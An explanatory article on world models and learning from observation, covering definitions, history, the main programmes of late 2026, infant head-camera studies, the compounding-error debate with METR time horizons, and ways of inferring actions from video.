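# World models and learning from observation as routes to advanced machine intelligence

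## What a world model is and who is building one

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment, such as a kitchen, road, video game or factory, will change, usually given an action. It is almost always a neural network trained on video, sensor readings or records of what a robot did. Several research groups believe that machines will gain broad, human-like competence mainly by learning such models from observation, and that training on more text will not be enough. The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and former chief AI scientist at Meta, who founded the company AMI Labs to pursue the idea. He calls the goal *advanced machine intelligence*, which AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) describes as AI that understands how the world works, has lasting memory, reasons, plans, and stays safe and under control. In *World Models*,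 a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) rejects the more common term "artificial general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence itself highly specialised.

The rival to world models in these debates is the large language model (LLM), a network that developers train mainly to predict the next piece of text and then tune to answer and act. ChatGPT runs on one. Both camps rely on self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the data itself, so nobody has to label anything. Developers hide the next word or video frame, let the network guess it, and correct the network according to the size of its error. The camps disagree about which data to learn from and what to predict.

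### The definition, with a cup

Mathematically, a world model is a conditional probability distribution, p(s' | s, a). It gives the probability of each possible next state of the environment, s', given the current state, s, and the action taken, a. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) takes this expression from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, where it describes how the real environment behaves. A world model is a learned approximation of that behaviour, which the agent can run without acting in the real environment.

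Suppose a cup stands on a table with the centre of its base 10 centimetres from the edge, and a robot arm can push it outwards. Friction varies a little, so one push moves the cup 4 centimetres half of the time, 3 centimetres a quarter of the time and 5 centimetres a quarter of the time. Those three probabilities are the world model for this action. The arm's software can apply them to the starting position, then to each result, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout (Oh reserves "trajectory" for a sequence in the real environment). After two pushes, the chance that the cup has reached the edge and tipped over is 1 in 16, about 6%. After three, it is 63 in 64, about 98%. If the task is to bring the cup as close to the edge as possible with less than one chance in ten of a fall, the arm should push twice and stop. Planning means searching over action sequences by predicting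 the outcome of each, and here it finds the answer without dropping a cup.

The alternative is a policy, a network that maps what the system perceives directly to an action. Its developers might record a person placing cups near the edge a few thousand times and train the network to output, for each camera image, the push that the person gave. The network doesn't have to compute where the cup will end up. On images like those in the recordings, it may do as well as the planner, and it will be faster because it needs only one pass through a network instead of a search. However, it is harder to adapt to a new task. If the cup should now land in a bin below the table, the planner can keep its three probabilities and search for a sequence of pushes that ends past the edge, while the policy needs new recordings. Much of Oh's case for world models is that knowledge of how the environment works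 carries over from one task to the next, whereas an agent that learned only from one task's rewards has to start over.

LeCun draws the same distinction more sharply. He argues that a system mapping states to actions cannot reason or imagine the effects of its actions, and he includes LLM-based agents in that class. This classification is too quick, because an LLM that writes out several plans and compares their likely results before acting is doing some prediction, if only in words. Oh also allows for "implicit" world models, which are networks whose representations capture predictive regularities although no separate part of them computes p(s' | s, a). Experiments are needed to determine how good such implicit models are.

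The action a in the formula matters because predicting what usually comes next is different from predicting what an action will cause. In ordinary kitchen videos, a cup close to the edge often stays safe because somebody notices it and moves it back. A network that learns only what usually comes next could learn from such videos that a hand will appear. A robot arm instead needs to predict what will happen if it pushes the cup. Oh presents this as the step from association to intervention in computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, and LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention. Researchers call a predictor action-conditioned if it takes the action as an input.

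### Why the state has to be inferred

The arithmetic with the cup assumed that the state was known. A real system receives only observations, such as video frames, and each one leaves out much of the state. A single frame of a sliding cup can look identical to one of a cup at rest, so the system needs a second frame to work out the speed. If the cup is opaque, no frame shows whether it is full, though how far it moved when last pushed is a good clue. The system therefore has to infer the state from what it has observed and done so far.

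Oh describes a common design with four parts. Write o for an observation and z for its representation, the list of numbers into which a network turns it. Write h for a running memory of the past, and put a prime on whatever belongs to the next step. Then:

- the memory update computes h' = H(h, z, a), folding the last representation and action into the memory;
- the encoder, the network that turns observations into representations, draws z' from q(z' | h', o');
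- the predictor draws its own guess, ẑ', from p(ẑ' | h'), without access to the new observation;
- the decoder turns h' and z' back into an observation, for instance a picture.

The memory and the representation together stand in for the state s. While the system receives frames from the real world, the encoder corrects it at every step. In a rollout no new frames arrive, so the guess ẑ' replaces z' and is used to make the next guess. A small early error can therefore grow. Sampling the guess at random, instead of computing one fixed answer, means the same starting point can lead to several futures, as with the cup's three distances. Not every design has all four parts. The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun favours, predicts representations and does not need to generate the picture.

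### Where the idea comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. His hypothesis was about minds and included no mechanism that anyone could build. LeCun finds an early mechanism in optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best sequence of commands for a machine, and cites the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962. Engineers wrote the equations of motion for these methods themselves. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a neural network should learn them instead. A recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps, would predict what follows an action, and a second network would learn from those predictions to choose actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) combines real and imagined experience.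 After each real step, the agent improves its model and then practises on steps that the model generates, so it needs fewer real ones.

David Ha and Schmidhuber applied the scheme to video-game images in 2018. Their encoder compressed each frame, a recurrent network predicted the next representation, and a very small policy chose the moves. For one task, based on the shooting game *Doom*, they trained the policy entirely inside rollouts, and it then worked in the actual game. The policy could learn to exploit mistakes in the imagined game, so they made the rollouts more random to prevent this. In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed a whole system around the predictor, with modules for perception, memory, cost and action. He also proposed JEPA and planning at several time scales at once.

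### Three things under one name

Oh remarks that researchers use the term "world model" inconsistently. Companies have added to the confusion by applying it to systems that make predictions for control, generate explorable video or build 3D scenes. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

AMI Labs is working on predictors for control. Its launch statement, which Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces, says that much sensor data is unpredictable, so a model should ignore the unpredictable details and forecast only an abstract representation. EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* adds that the training data will be mainly visual. In the cup example, such a model would output a list of numbers rather than a picture, and a planner could compute from them that a fall is likely. LeCun says that world models should not be simulators, digital twins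 (running software copies of a particular machine or plant), generative models or video generators, which excludes most of what other companies sell under the name. The field has not settled on his definition.

Google DeepMind's Genie models and Odyssey's Odyssey-3 generate video that a user can explore. The user describes a place in words and then moves through it, and the system generates each new frame in response. Genie 3, from August 2025, ran at 24 frames per second. These systems take actions as input, but they output observations, and a convincing video of a falling cup can still show it falling at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

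World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li co-founded, builds 3D scenes. Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that the company's first commercial product, Marble, makes persistent 3D worlds that users can download. A newer model, Atlas, starts from a single photograph and fills in what the camera did not capture, according to CzechCrunch's *Do Ameriky přijela s 20 dolary, teď mění svět AI*; World Labs has opened it only to selected partners. In the running example, a user would get a room with a table and a cup that can be viewed from any side. This still scene fixes where things are, but somebody must add dynamics to find out what a push does, for example by loading the scene into a physics simulator. World Labs plans to go beyond still scenes, and AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026) lists action-conditioned simulation among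 the things such systems will offer.

The borders between these products are shifting, mostly because developers of video models want to control robots. Runway's co-chief executive, Germanidis, describes a video model, an interface generator and a robot model as different applications of one video-trained network in *Runway*, an essay written with a newsletter that the company sponsors. The robot model, Praxis-1, is a world action model, a single system that both predicts future observations and produces actions. Odyssey instead attaches a separate controller for each use to translate its model's predictions into commands. According to Inc. Russia, Odyssey says that a few dozen hours of demonstrations were enough to run several robot arms, and that the arms recovered from failed grasps although the demonstrations contained none. If that holds up outside the company's own trials, it would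 mean that learning to generate video also taught the network something useful for controlling robots.

### The main programmes in late 2026

The uses below are the ones the developers give. In the table, "input" means what a user supplies, not training data.

| Programme | What it predicts | From what data | For what use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Abstract representations of what follows an action | Mainly visual data, also other sensors | Industrial control, robotics, healthcare, wearable devices |
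| Google DeepMind (Genie series, now at Genie 4) | The next video frames, in response to the user's moves | Internet video without action labels, for the first Genie; input: text or an image | Explorable worlds, training of agents; Waymo uses Genie 3 to simulate driving |
| World Labs (Marble, Atlas) | A 3D scene, including parts out of the camera's view | Input: one or a few photographs | Film effects, games, practice environments for robots |
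| Nvidia (Cosmos 3) | Video, audio and action sequences | Text, images, video, audio and actions | Open models for builders of robots and self-driving cars |
| Runway (Solaris, Praxis-1) | Video frames, screen interfaces and robot actions | Large-scale video, then data from the particular robot | Media, software interfaces, robot control |
| Odyssey (Odyssey-3) | The next video frames, in response to the user's moves | Captioned internet video, gameplay with key and mouse records, physics simulations | Games, robotics, autonomous driving |
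| MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi (PAN, now at PAN 2) | The next stretch of video after an action described in words | Video paired with descriptions of actions | Trying out actions in simulation before an agent takes them |

Three of the seven belong to very large companies: Google DeepMind, Nvidia's Cosmos team and, since November 2026, World Labs. MBZUAI is an academic institution. The young companies have raised unusually large sums. AMI Labs announced a $1.03 billion round in March 2026, led jointly by Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos's investment office. Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's value before the new money at $3.5 billion, when it was less than three months old. Odyssey raised $310 million in June. The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to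 simulate physical world* (2026) named Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD, rival AI chip makers, among the backers.

AMD agreed on 28 September 2026 to buy World Labs, which had raised roughly $1 billion, for $8.2 billion in shares (Oreskovic, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirmed on 17 November that the deal had closed. Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026) gives the closing date as 13 November, citing the financial site AI Stock Wire, and reports that AMD issued 14,978,322 new shares, worth about $8.0 billion at that day's price. The value may have been lower because the agreement tied the number of shares to AMD's average price over the ten trading days before closing, though AMD has not said so. Fei-Fei Li is now AMD's chief scientist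 and still leads the World Labs team with two of her co-founders.

Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs, World Labs and Odyssey and is also developing its own Cosmos. AMD invested in World Labs and Odyssey, and later bought World Labs. Both companies sell the processors that world models run on, so they stand to gain from the field's growth whichever design succeeds. Their investments are therefore weak evidence of whether any of the designs works.

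AMI Labs has no product yet. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat said at a conference panel in September 2026 that the company was still in its research phase, and he later told a reporter that it had no plans to announce products or dates, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*. For now, outsiders can judge its approach only by published research, much of which members of its team did at Meta before the company existed.

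## The case for learning from observation rather than text

The argument for training machines on observation has four premises, and a reader can accept some without the others. The senses must supply enough data. A learner must be able to extract knowledge from that data, as children appear to do. Systems trained on text must have a defect that more text will not fix, and the best-known candidate is that their errors accumulate over long tasks. Finally, observation alone must be nearly sufficient, because recordings of people's lives are easier to collect than a machine's own experience.

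### A four-year-old's data and a chatbot's

The first premise comes with a calculation, which LeCun gave in his Brown lecture. Developers train a typical LLM on about 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which they cut text, and each token takes up about 3 bytes:

3 × 10^13 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

A person reading nine hours a day at 250 words a minute would need some 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun counts two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second:

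5.76 × 10^7 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes a second = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

He concludes that the child has seen more data than the LLM, and he repeated the comparison at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

The totals for vision and text are too close to support the claim that vision supplies more data. If each optic nerve fibre carried three-quarters of a byte a second instead of one, the text total would be larger. Even so, it is striking that the two are roughly equal, because people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. Video therefore offers a very large supply of other data to developers who worry about running out of good text.

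Byte counts, however, measure how much data a channel carries, and a learner may gain little from most of it. Video is highly redundant. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, measured this with a network that predicts one video frame from another a fraction of a second earlier. When they also revealed a tenth of the later frame, the error on the parts that stayed hidden fell by 90%. Most of the later frame therefore added little new information. If we discount the child's total tenfold, the text total is nearly eight times larger. The discount is only illustrative, since text is redundant too, and a learner that trains by prediction needs some redundancy because it can learn only if the next frame depends partly on the last one.

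One objection to learning from observation is that text already condenses what people have observed. A warning not to leave cups near the edge of a table when the cat is about summarises many hours of other people's experience with cats and cups. But writers leave out what they expect readers to know, and hardly anyone records that a gentle push moves a cup four centimetres. The objection is therefore strong for history or law, where the knowledge is mostly in the writing, but weak for controlling a robot arm.

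Children who are blind from birth receive none of the 1.15 × 10^14 bytes of visual data, yet they learn to talk, find their way around a room and reason about objects. Vision therefore can't be necessary for these abilities. Hearing, touch and movement also supply sensory data, but the calculation counted only the optic nerve, so a defender who appeals to these other sources can't rely on that figure. The appeal also shifts the argument from watching to acting, since a child learns the shape of a cup by touch mainly by moving a hand over it.

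A child's four years of data are only part of what produces the child's abilities, because evolution has already given the newborn's brain a structure that the child doesn't have to learn. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is less than a gigabyte, so it cannot store much detailed knowledge of the world, but it can specify a good deal of wiring. Aw and colleagues suggest that children inherit a small scaffold: an architecture, a learning rule and some fixed procedures for reading out motion, depth and objects. On that view, experience supplies the content, and engineers have to design the scaffold themselves.

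A child's input is far smaller than a language model's when counted in words instead of bytes. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child hears over 42 million words between the ages of one and five. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, nearly half a million times as many. One possible explanation for how children learn language from so few words is that they can see what people are talking about. Researchers can test this by training a network on the sights and speech a child receives.

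### What networks learn from infants' head cameras

The best-known early test, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. The recordings yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The researchers trained two encoders together, one for frames and one for utterances, so that a frame and an utterance from the same moment received similar representations and mismatched pairs received dissimilar ones.

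In a test modeled on one that psychologists use with infants, the network received a word and four pictures and had to choose the picture that matched. It was right 61.6% of the time on 22 concepts that were common in the child's recordings, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the utterances so that they no longer matched the frames, a newly trained network scored 26.7%, so the original network had learned from the pairing. CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned from 400 million captioned web images, scored only a little higher than the original, at 66.7%. The gap was much wider on pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, where the child-trained network scored 34.7% and CLIP 99.4%, because the child-trained network had learned mainly what things looked like in that child's surroundings.

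Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the exercise with three children and automatic transcripts. The best networks scored between 43% and 51% on 41 categories, again with four pictures to choose from. For the original child, about 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy on the 22 concepts from 56.9% to 63.2%. They suggest that the gain may have been small because the extra hours showed similar scenes with similar speech, and because some of the test pictures are hard for any network, including CLIP. The first explanation is an example of the redundancy objection. But *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which draws on head-camera images from 87 infant mealtimes, proposes that infants can generalise from so few examples because they see the same individual objects repeatedly.

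BabyView, a newer collection, has more than 860 hours of video from over thirty children. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two standard kinds of vision-language model, which handle both images and text, on BabyView alone. They tested the models on nouns, adjectives and simple grammar, using questions on which guessing gives 50%. The models did little better than guessing, scoring 53.6% and 50.5%. The same designs reached 66.5% and 61.9% when trained on a similar quantity of ordinary photographs with written captions.

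Much of the difference arises because people seldom describe what a child is looking at. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to score how well each utterance in BabyView matched the child's view at that moment. On average, only 12.64% of utterances matched closely, though the share was twice as high in some families as in others. Parents talk to each other, or about things that aren't present, such as cows they will see in Ohio. But poor matching can't explain all of the difference. When Lin and colleagues deliberately mismatched three-quarters of the captions in their photograph collection, one of the models still scored 61.2%. The correctly matched quarter was enough for that score, perhaps because the photographs were clear and varied, unlike an infant's blurred view of the same few rooms.

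Training on images did not improve the models' language either. A text network that learned only from the BabyView transcripts scored 72.4% on separate tests of grammar and word meaning, and 71.4% after further training with the pictures. These results don't yet support the idea that sight explains how children learn language from so few words. Infants may still be using sight in ways that current training methods miss. The possibilities Lin and colleagues suggest are following a speaker's gaze, linking a remark to something that happened a minute earlier, and connecting words to actions.

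Lin and colleagues' results look worse than those of Vong and colleagues partly because the tests differ. Vong and colleagues tested frequent words, using frames from the same child's life. Lin and colleagues included rare words and grammar, and some of their pictures were cartoons.

A network can learn a good deal more from the same recordings when its task is to predict movement and doesn't involve words. Aw and colleagues trained their Zero-shot World Model on 868 hours of BabyView. The network receives one full frame and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, recorded 150 to 450 milliseconds later, and fills in the rest. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few visible patches of the second mainly show how things moved. To find an object after training, the researchers shift one small patch and let the network predict the consequences. Whatever moves with the patch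 belongs to the same object. "Zero-shot" means that the network needs no labelled examples for such tasks.

The model tracked moving points about as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data, though slightly worse on synthetic scenes. Given views from two positions, it was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was farther away. It scored nearly perfectly on most categories of a new test in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. A version trained on only 132 hours of one child's video did about as well on most tasks. V-JEPA 2, a model of the type LeCun favours, did well on the hand test after its usual training on about a million hours of internet video, but not after training on BabyView.

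The hand test is lenient because it reveals where the hand ends up and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was. The comparison with V-JEPA 2 also comes from the developers of the competing model. Even so, 132 hours is less than 1% of a four-year-old's waking life, and it was enough to learn depth, motion and the immediate effects of contact. This supports observation as a kind of data, but it also suggests that the volume of data in LeCun's calculation is less important, at least for these basic skills.

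The model does not attach names to anything. It has no memory beyond two frames, so the researchers could not test object permanence, the knowledge that a toy behind a cushion still exists. It also makes a single prediction when several futures are possible, which makes its predicted images blurry and unsuited to long predictions. Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn these things from a child's video alone.

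### Whether errors compound

Since 2023, LeCun has popularised an argument that LLMs must fail at long tasks whatever their training data. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that every step has a probability e of introducing a fatal mistake. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − e)^n

If errors are independent and any one of them causes failure, a system that is right 99.9% of the time at each step has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step job and less than a 1% chance of completing a 5,000-step job.

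The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent. They often cluster, because an LLM that misreads a task makes many mistakes in the same job. If a thousand-step job produces one mistake on average, as in the example, but mistakes come in groups of ten, then nine jobs out of ten contain none. The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. A programming agent, which is an LLM that can run commands and read the results, gets an error message when its code fails. If it fixes nine mistakes in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.37 to 0.90.

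The argument also applies to world models, because errors grow in their rollouts too. The usual remedy is to take a new observation after every action or two and plan again. An LLM agent does something comparable when it reads the output of a test.

Long agent runs help test the theory. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that human experts have also done. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, not how long the model runs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) lists horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, about two hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can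 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The formula is partly right, since success still falls as tasks get longer, but it treats e as fixed by the method, and e has been dropping. If we apply the formula to METR's scale and assume a constant chance of failure per hour of human work, that chance must fall about twentyfold for the horizon to grow from two hours to forty. It did so in models that still write one token at a time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January edition of METR's figures, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so no slowdown is visible yet.

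These figures come from software tasks, in which an agent can check much of its work by running it. The title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a reason to treat the figures with caution. METR added much longer tasks, for which it estimated how long a human would take, and some that depend on judgement. Models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

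Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons than METR's chart. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict. This is roughly what we would expect if correction keeps errors from compounding, because real work has fewer automatic checks than a benchmark. LeCun's argument therefore does not prove that LLMs cannot do long tasks. It better supports the weaker claim that any system is unreliable over long tasks when it can't find out that it has made a mistake.

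### Watching and acting

An agent usually has to act to find out that it is wrong, and some critics of text disagree with LeCun on this point. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who devised Dyna, argue that human data is approaching its limits in mathematics, coding and science, and cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. They say agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as a user's heart rate or exam results instead of a rater's opinion. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated some 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

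Silver and Sutton expect agents to build world models from their own experience and plan with them. By their standard, internet video is also human data, because people chose the actions in it. LeCun gives priority to learning by observation. In his Brown lecture, he advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a learned model, except when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome. Reinforcement learning would then be used to correct the model or the part that scores outcomes. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly about where most of the knowledge should come from.

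The main technical objection to learning from observation is confounding, which arises when something hidden influences both what people do and what happens next. In 200 videos of people carrying opaque cups, for example, half the cups might be full and half nearly empty. If people mostly use two hands for the full cups, and the nearly empty ones never spill, a model that can't see how full the cups are could wrongly infer that using two hands causes spills.

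| | Carried with two hands | Carried with one hand |
|---|---|---|
| Full cups | 80 carried, 8 spill (10%) | 20 carried, 4 spill (20%) |
| Nearly empty cups | 20 carried, none spill | 80 carried, none spill |
| All cups | 100 carried, 8 spill (8%) | 100 carried, 4 spill (4%) |

Using two hands halves the risk of spilling a full cup, but a network that cannot tell which cups are full will predict that it doubles the risk, because the network has only the spill rates for all cups combined. More video of the same kind will only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. A robot that chose its grip at random would spill on 5% of two-handed carries and 10% of one-handed ones, because its choice would not depend on how full the cup was.

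Video often does not show why people act as they do, and how much this matters depends on what the network has to predict. Over a few hundred milliseconds, pixels that move together nearly always belong to the same object, and hidden motives have little effect on how they move. That may be why the model of Aw and colleagues did well without any record of actions. Prediction becomes harder when people choose their actions for reasons the camera does not show, as drivers, nurses and cooks routinely do.

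Evidence from children is mixed on whether observation alone is enough to learn language. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants, to whom adults seldom speak directly. The infants knew common nouns and greeting terms, and they could have learned the greeting terms only by overhearing them. However, *What exactly is Universal Grammar* cites hearing children of deaf parents as evidence that exposure to speech alone is not enough. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which two-year-olds who received no feedback while learning new object names did no better than chance five minutes later.

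Infants choose where to look even when they seem only to watch. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye-tracking from 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers to build training images for a neural network, centered on where the toddlers looked, and compared them with images cropped at random. The toddlers' choices helped the network learn about objects. A head-camera recording therefore contains some of the benefit of acting, because a child decided where to point the camera.

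The effort needed to learn by acting depends on the setting. To reliably distinguish a 5% spill rate from a 10% one, the robot would have to carry several hundred cups with each grip. AlphaProof could make its 100 million attempts because a failed proof uses only computing time. Silver and Sutton's order of priorities therefore looks most convincing for software and mathematics, where trials take little effort and a program can check the result. For a machine that handles real cups, it makes sense to learn as much as possible from video first and save the trials for questions that video leaves confounded.

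## Choosing what the system watches and how it learns about actions

An action-conditioned predictor learns from examples that each contain an observation, an action and the observation that followed. Ordinary video supplies the observations but almost never the action. A kitchen video, for example, doesn't record how hard someone pushed each cup. Developers can collect data that includes actions, which is slow, or infer the actions from video, which introduces errors, and most do some of each.

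### What each kind of data leaves out

Internet video is the largest supply, but much of it is of little use for learning to handle objects because cameras cut away and hands are often out of view. In *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that no internet-scale collection exists for dexterous manipulation, the skilled handling of objects with the fingers. Their team at Apple used a headset to record 829 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's point of view, of people doing 194 kinds of tabletop task, such as tying shoelaces. The headset also tracked every finger joint in 3D. A later collection, EgoVerse, has 1,362 hours from 240 scenes, according to *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026). In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia collected 20,854 hours, much of it from homes, shops and workshops, where filming also raises questions of consent and privacy.

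Only part of a raw video collection is usable for training. For *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) began with about 18,000 hours of egocentric video and kept roughly 1,850. They cut the recordings into complete actions and discarded clips with poor picture quality, hand tracking or camera path estimates.

Computer games are a convenient source of recorded actions because software can log every key press. For its Video PreTraining (VPT) project in 2022, OpenAI paid people $20 an hour to play *Minecraft* with such a logger running. The equivalent for robots is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the commands and camera images. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, call expert demonstrations of this kind "incredibly expensive", since every hour takes up a robot and an operator. Simulators need neither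 and can record exact forces. However, Mei and colleagues note that simulators simplify the physics, handle soft objects such as cloth poorly, and need somebody to build each scene.

| Source | Typical scale in hours | Cost | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet video | About 1 million (V-JEPA 2); about 70,000 after filtering (VPT) | Cheap to collect, laborious to filter | Actions, forces, touch |
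| Gameplay with recorded inputs | About 2,000 (VPT) | $20 an hour in wages (VPT) | Real physics, forces, touch |
| Egocentric video | 829 (Hoque and colleagues) to 20,854 (Zheng and colleagues) | Wages and a head camera | Forces, touch, most failures; actions, unless software tracks the hands |
| Robot teleoperation | 273 on a two-armed robot (Yuan and colleagues) | High: a robot and an operator for every hour | Usually touch; variety; most failures |
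| Simulators | 81 in a simulated kitchen (Yuan and colleagues); more on demand | Building scenes, computing time | Realism, above all for soft objects |

Failures are easy to overlook in this list because people who record demonstrations usually want to show the task done properly. A model trained only on people who place cups carefully has no examples of a cup going over the edge, so it cannot learn the probability that the planner in the first section most needed. Mei and colleagues suggest that video models could generate failed attempts to teach a robot how to recover, but this would help only if the model already predicts failures correctly.

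### Labelling video with an inverse dynamics model

VPT recovered actions with an inverse dynamics model, a network that receives the frames before and after a moment and outputs the action that came between them. If one frame shows the cup 10 centimetres from the edge and the next shows it at 6, the model should infer an outward push. The method has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of video with recorded actions. OpenAI used about 2,000 hours from its paid players.
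2. Train the inverse dynamics model on that set.
3. Run it on a much larger set without actions, so that each frame receives an estimated key press and mouse movement. OpenAI labelled about 70,000 hours of *Minecraft* video from the internet.
4. Train the final network on the labelled video as if the actions were real.

OpenAI's final network was a policy, but the same labels could also train a world model. The method works because the inverse model needs far fewer labelled examples than a policy. It can use later frames that show what the player did, while a policy has to predict what the player intends to do next. Two later world models, Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC and Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, also learned about actions from small labelled sets.

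Some actions look identical on video. A player walking against a wall looks the same as one standing still, and a hand squeezing a rigid cup looks the same whether it squeezes gently or hard. A bigger difficulty for robots is that the small labelled dataset and the large unlabelled one must show the same kind of body. All *Minecraft* players use the same keys, but people in kitchen videos have no gripper commands for a model to infer.

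### Inferring latent actions, and how they go wrong

A latent action is a code that a network infers from the change between two frames, without any recorded actions. Google DeepMind's first Genie (2024) learned such codes from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. During training, an encoder received the past frames and the next one, and summarised the change by choosing one of only eight codes. A decoder then reconstructed the next frame from the past frames and the code. Because the decoder already had the past frames, the code was useful only for information that they did not determine.

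Having only eight codes limits how much information the encoder can pass to the decoder. With enough codes, the encoder could pass on the whole next frame, and the decoder would learn nothing about actions. The limit forces the encoder to use its codes for whatever reduces the error most, which in a platform game is usually the player's character running or jumping. After training, the developers removed the encoder and let the user choose the codes, which worked like buttons on a controller. Using this method on a robot would also require a small set of recorded actions from which to learn which code corresponds to which command.

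In other video, the change that reduces the error most may have nothing to do with the action. Suppose a head camera films a hand pushing a cup left or right while the wearer's head turns slightly left or right. If each frame is divided into 100 patches, the push changes 5 of them and the head turn shifts the other 95. Suppose also that only two codes are available, and that each patch whose direction of change the code does not specify adds one unit of error. Using the codes for the direction of the push leaves 95 units of error, while using them for the direction of the head turn leaves 5. Training minimises the error, so the two "actions" the system learns will be head turns.

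Fixing the camera to a tripod does not solve the problem if a colleague walks left or right in the background and changes 20 patches. The network then encodes the colleague's movement, because doing so leaves 5 units of error, whereas encoding the push leaves 20.

A developer who checks the codes only on human video may miss this mistake. If people turn their heads in the direction of the push eight times out of ten, the head-turn codes will match the push 80% of the time in that video. On a robot with a fixed camera, the match falls to chance. Four codes would let the network encode both the push and the head turn without error, but "push left" would then have two codes, one for each direction the head turns.

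One remedy is to subtract the camera's movement before training. *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses glasses that record their own position, and recalculates where each point in the later frame would have appeared had the head stayed still. The motionless background then has almost no movement to encode. The paper applies this to the prediction target of a world action model, not to latent actions, but its results confirm that head movement does harm. When the demonstrators kept their heads still, the versions that predicted pixels or image features improved, while the version that predicted stabilised 3D motion did equally well either way.

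Stabilising the camera would not remove the walking colleague's own movement. Newer latent-action methods therefore use some recorded data again. In villa-X, for example, the code must also help predict the robot's own joint positions, and a code that follows a passer-by is useless for that. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) describes a different approach, which pretrains a robot policy on four collections of egocentric video without added labels. It reports better results than with LAPA, which pretrains robot policies on latent actions.

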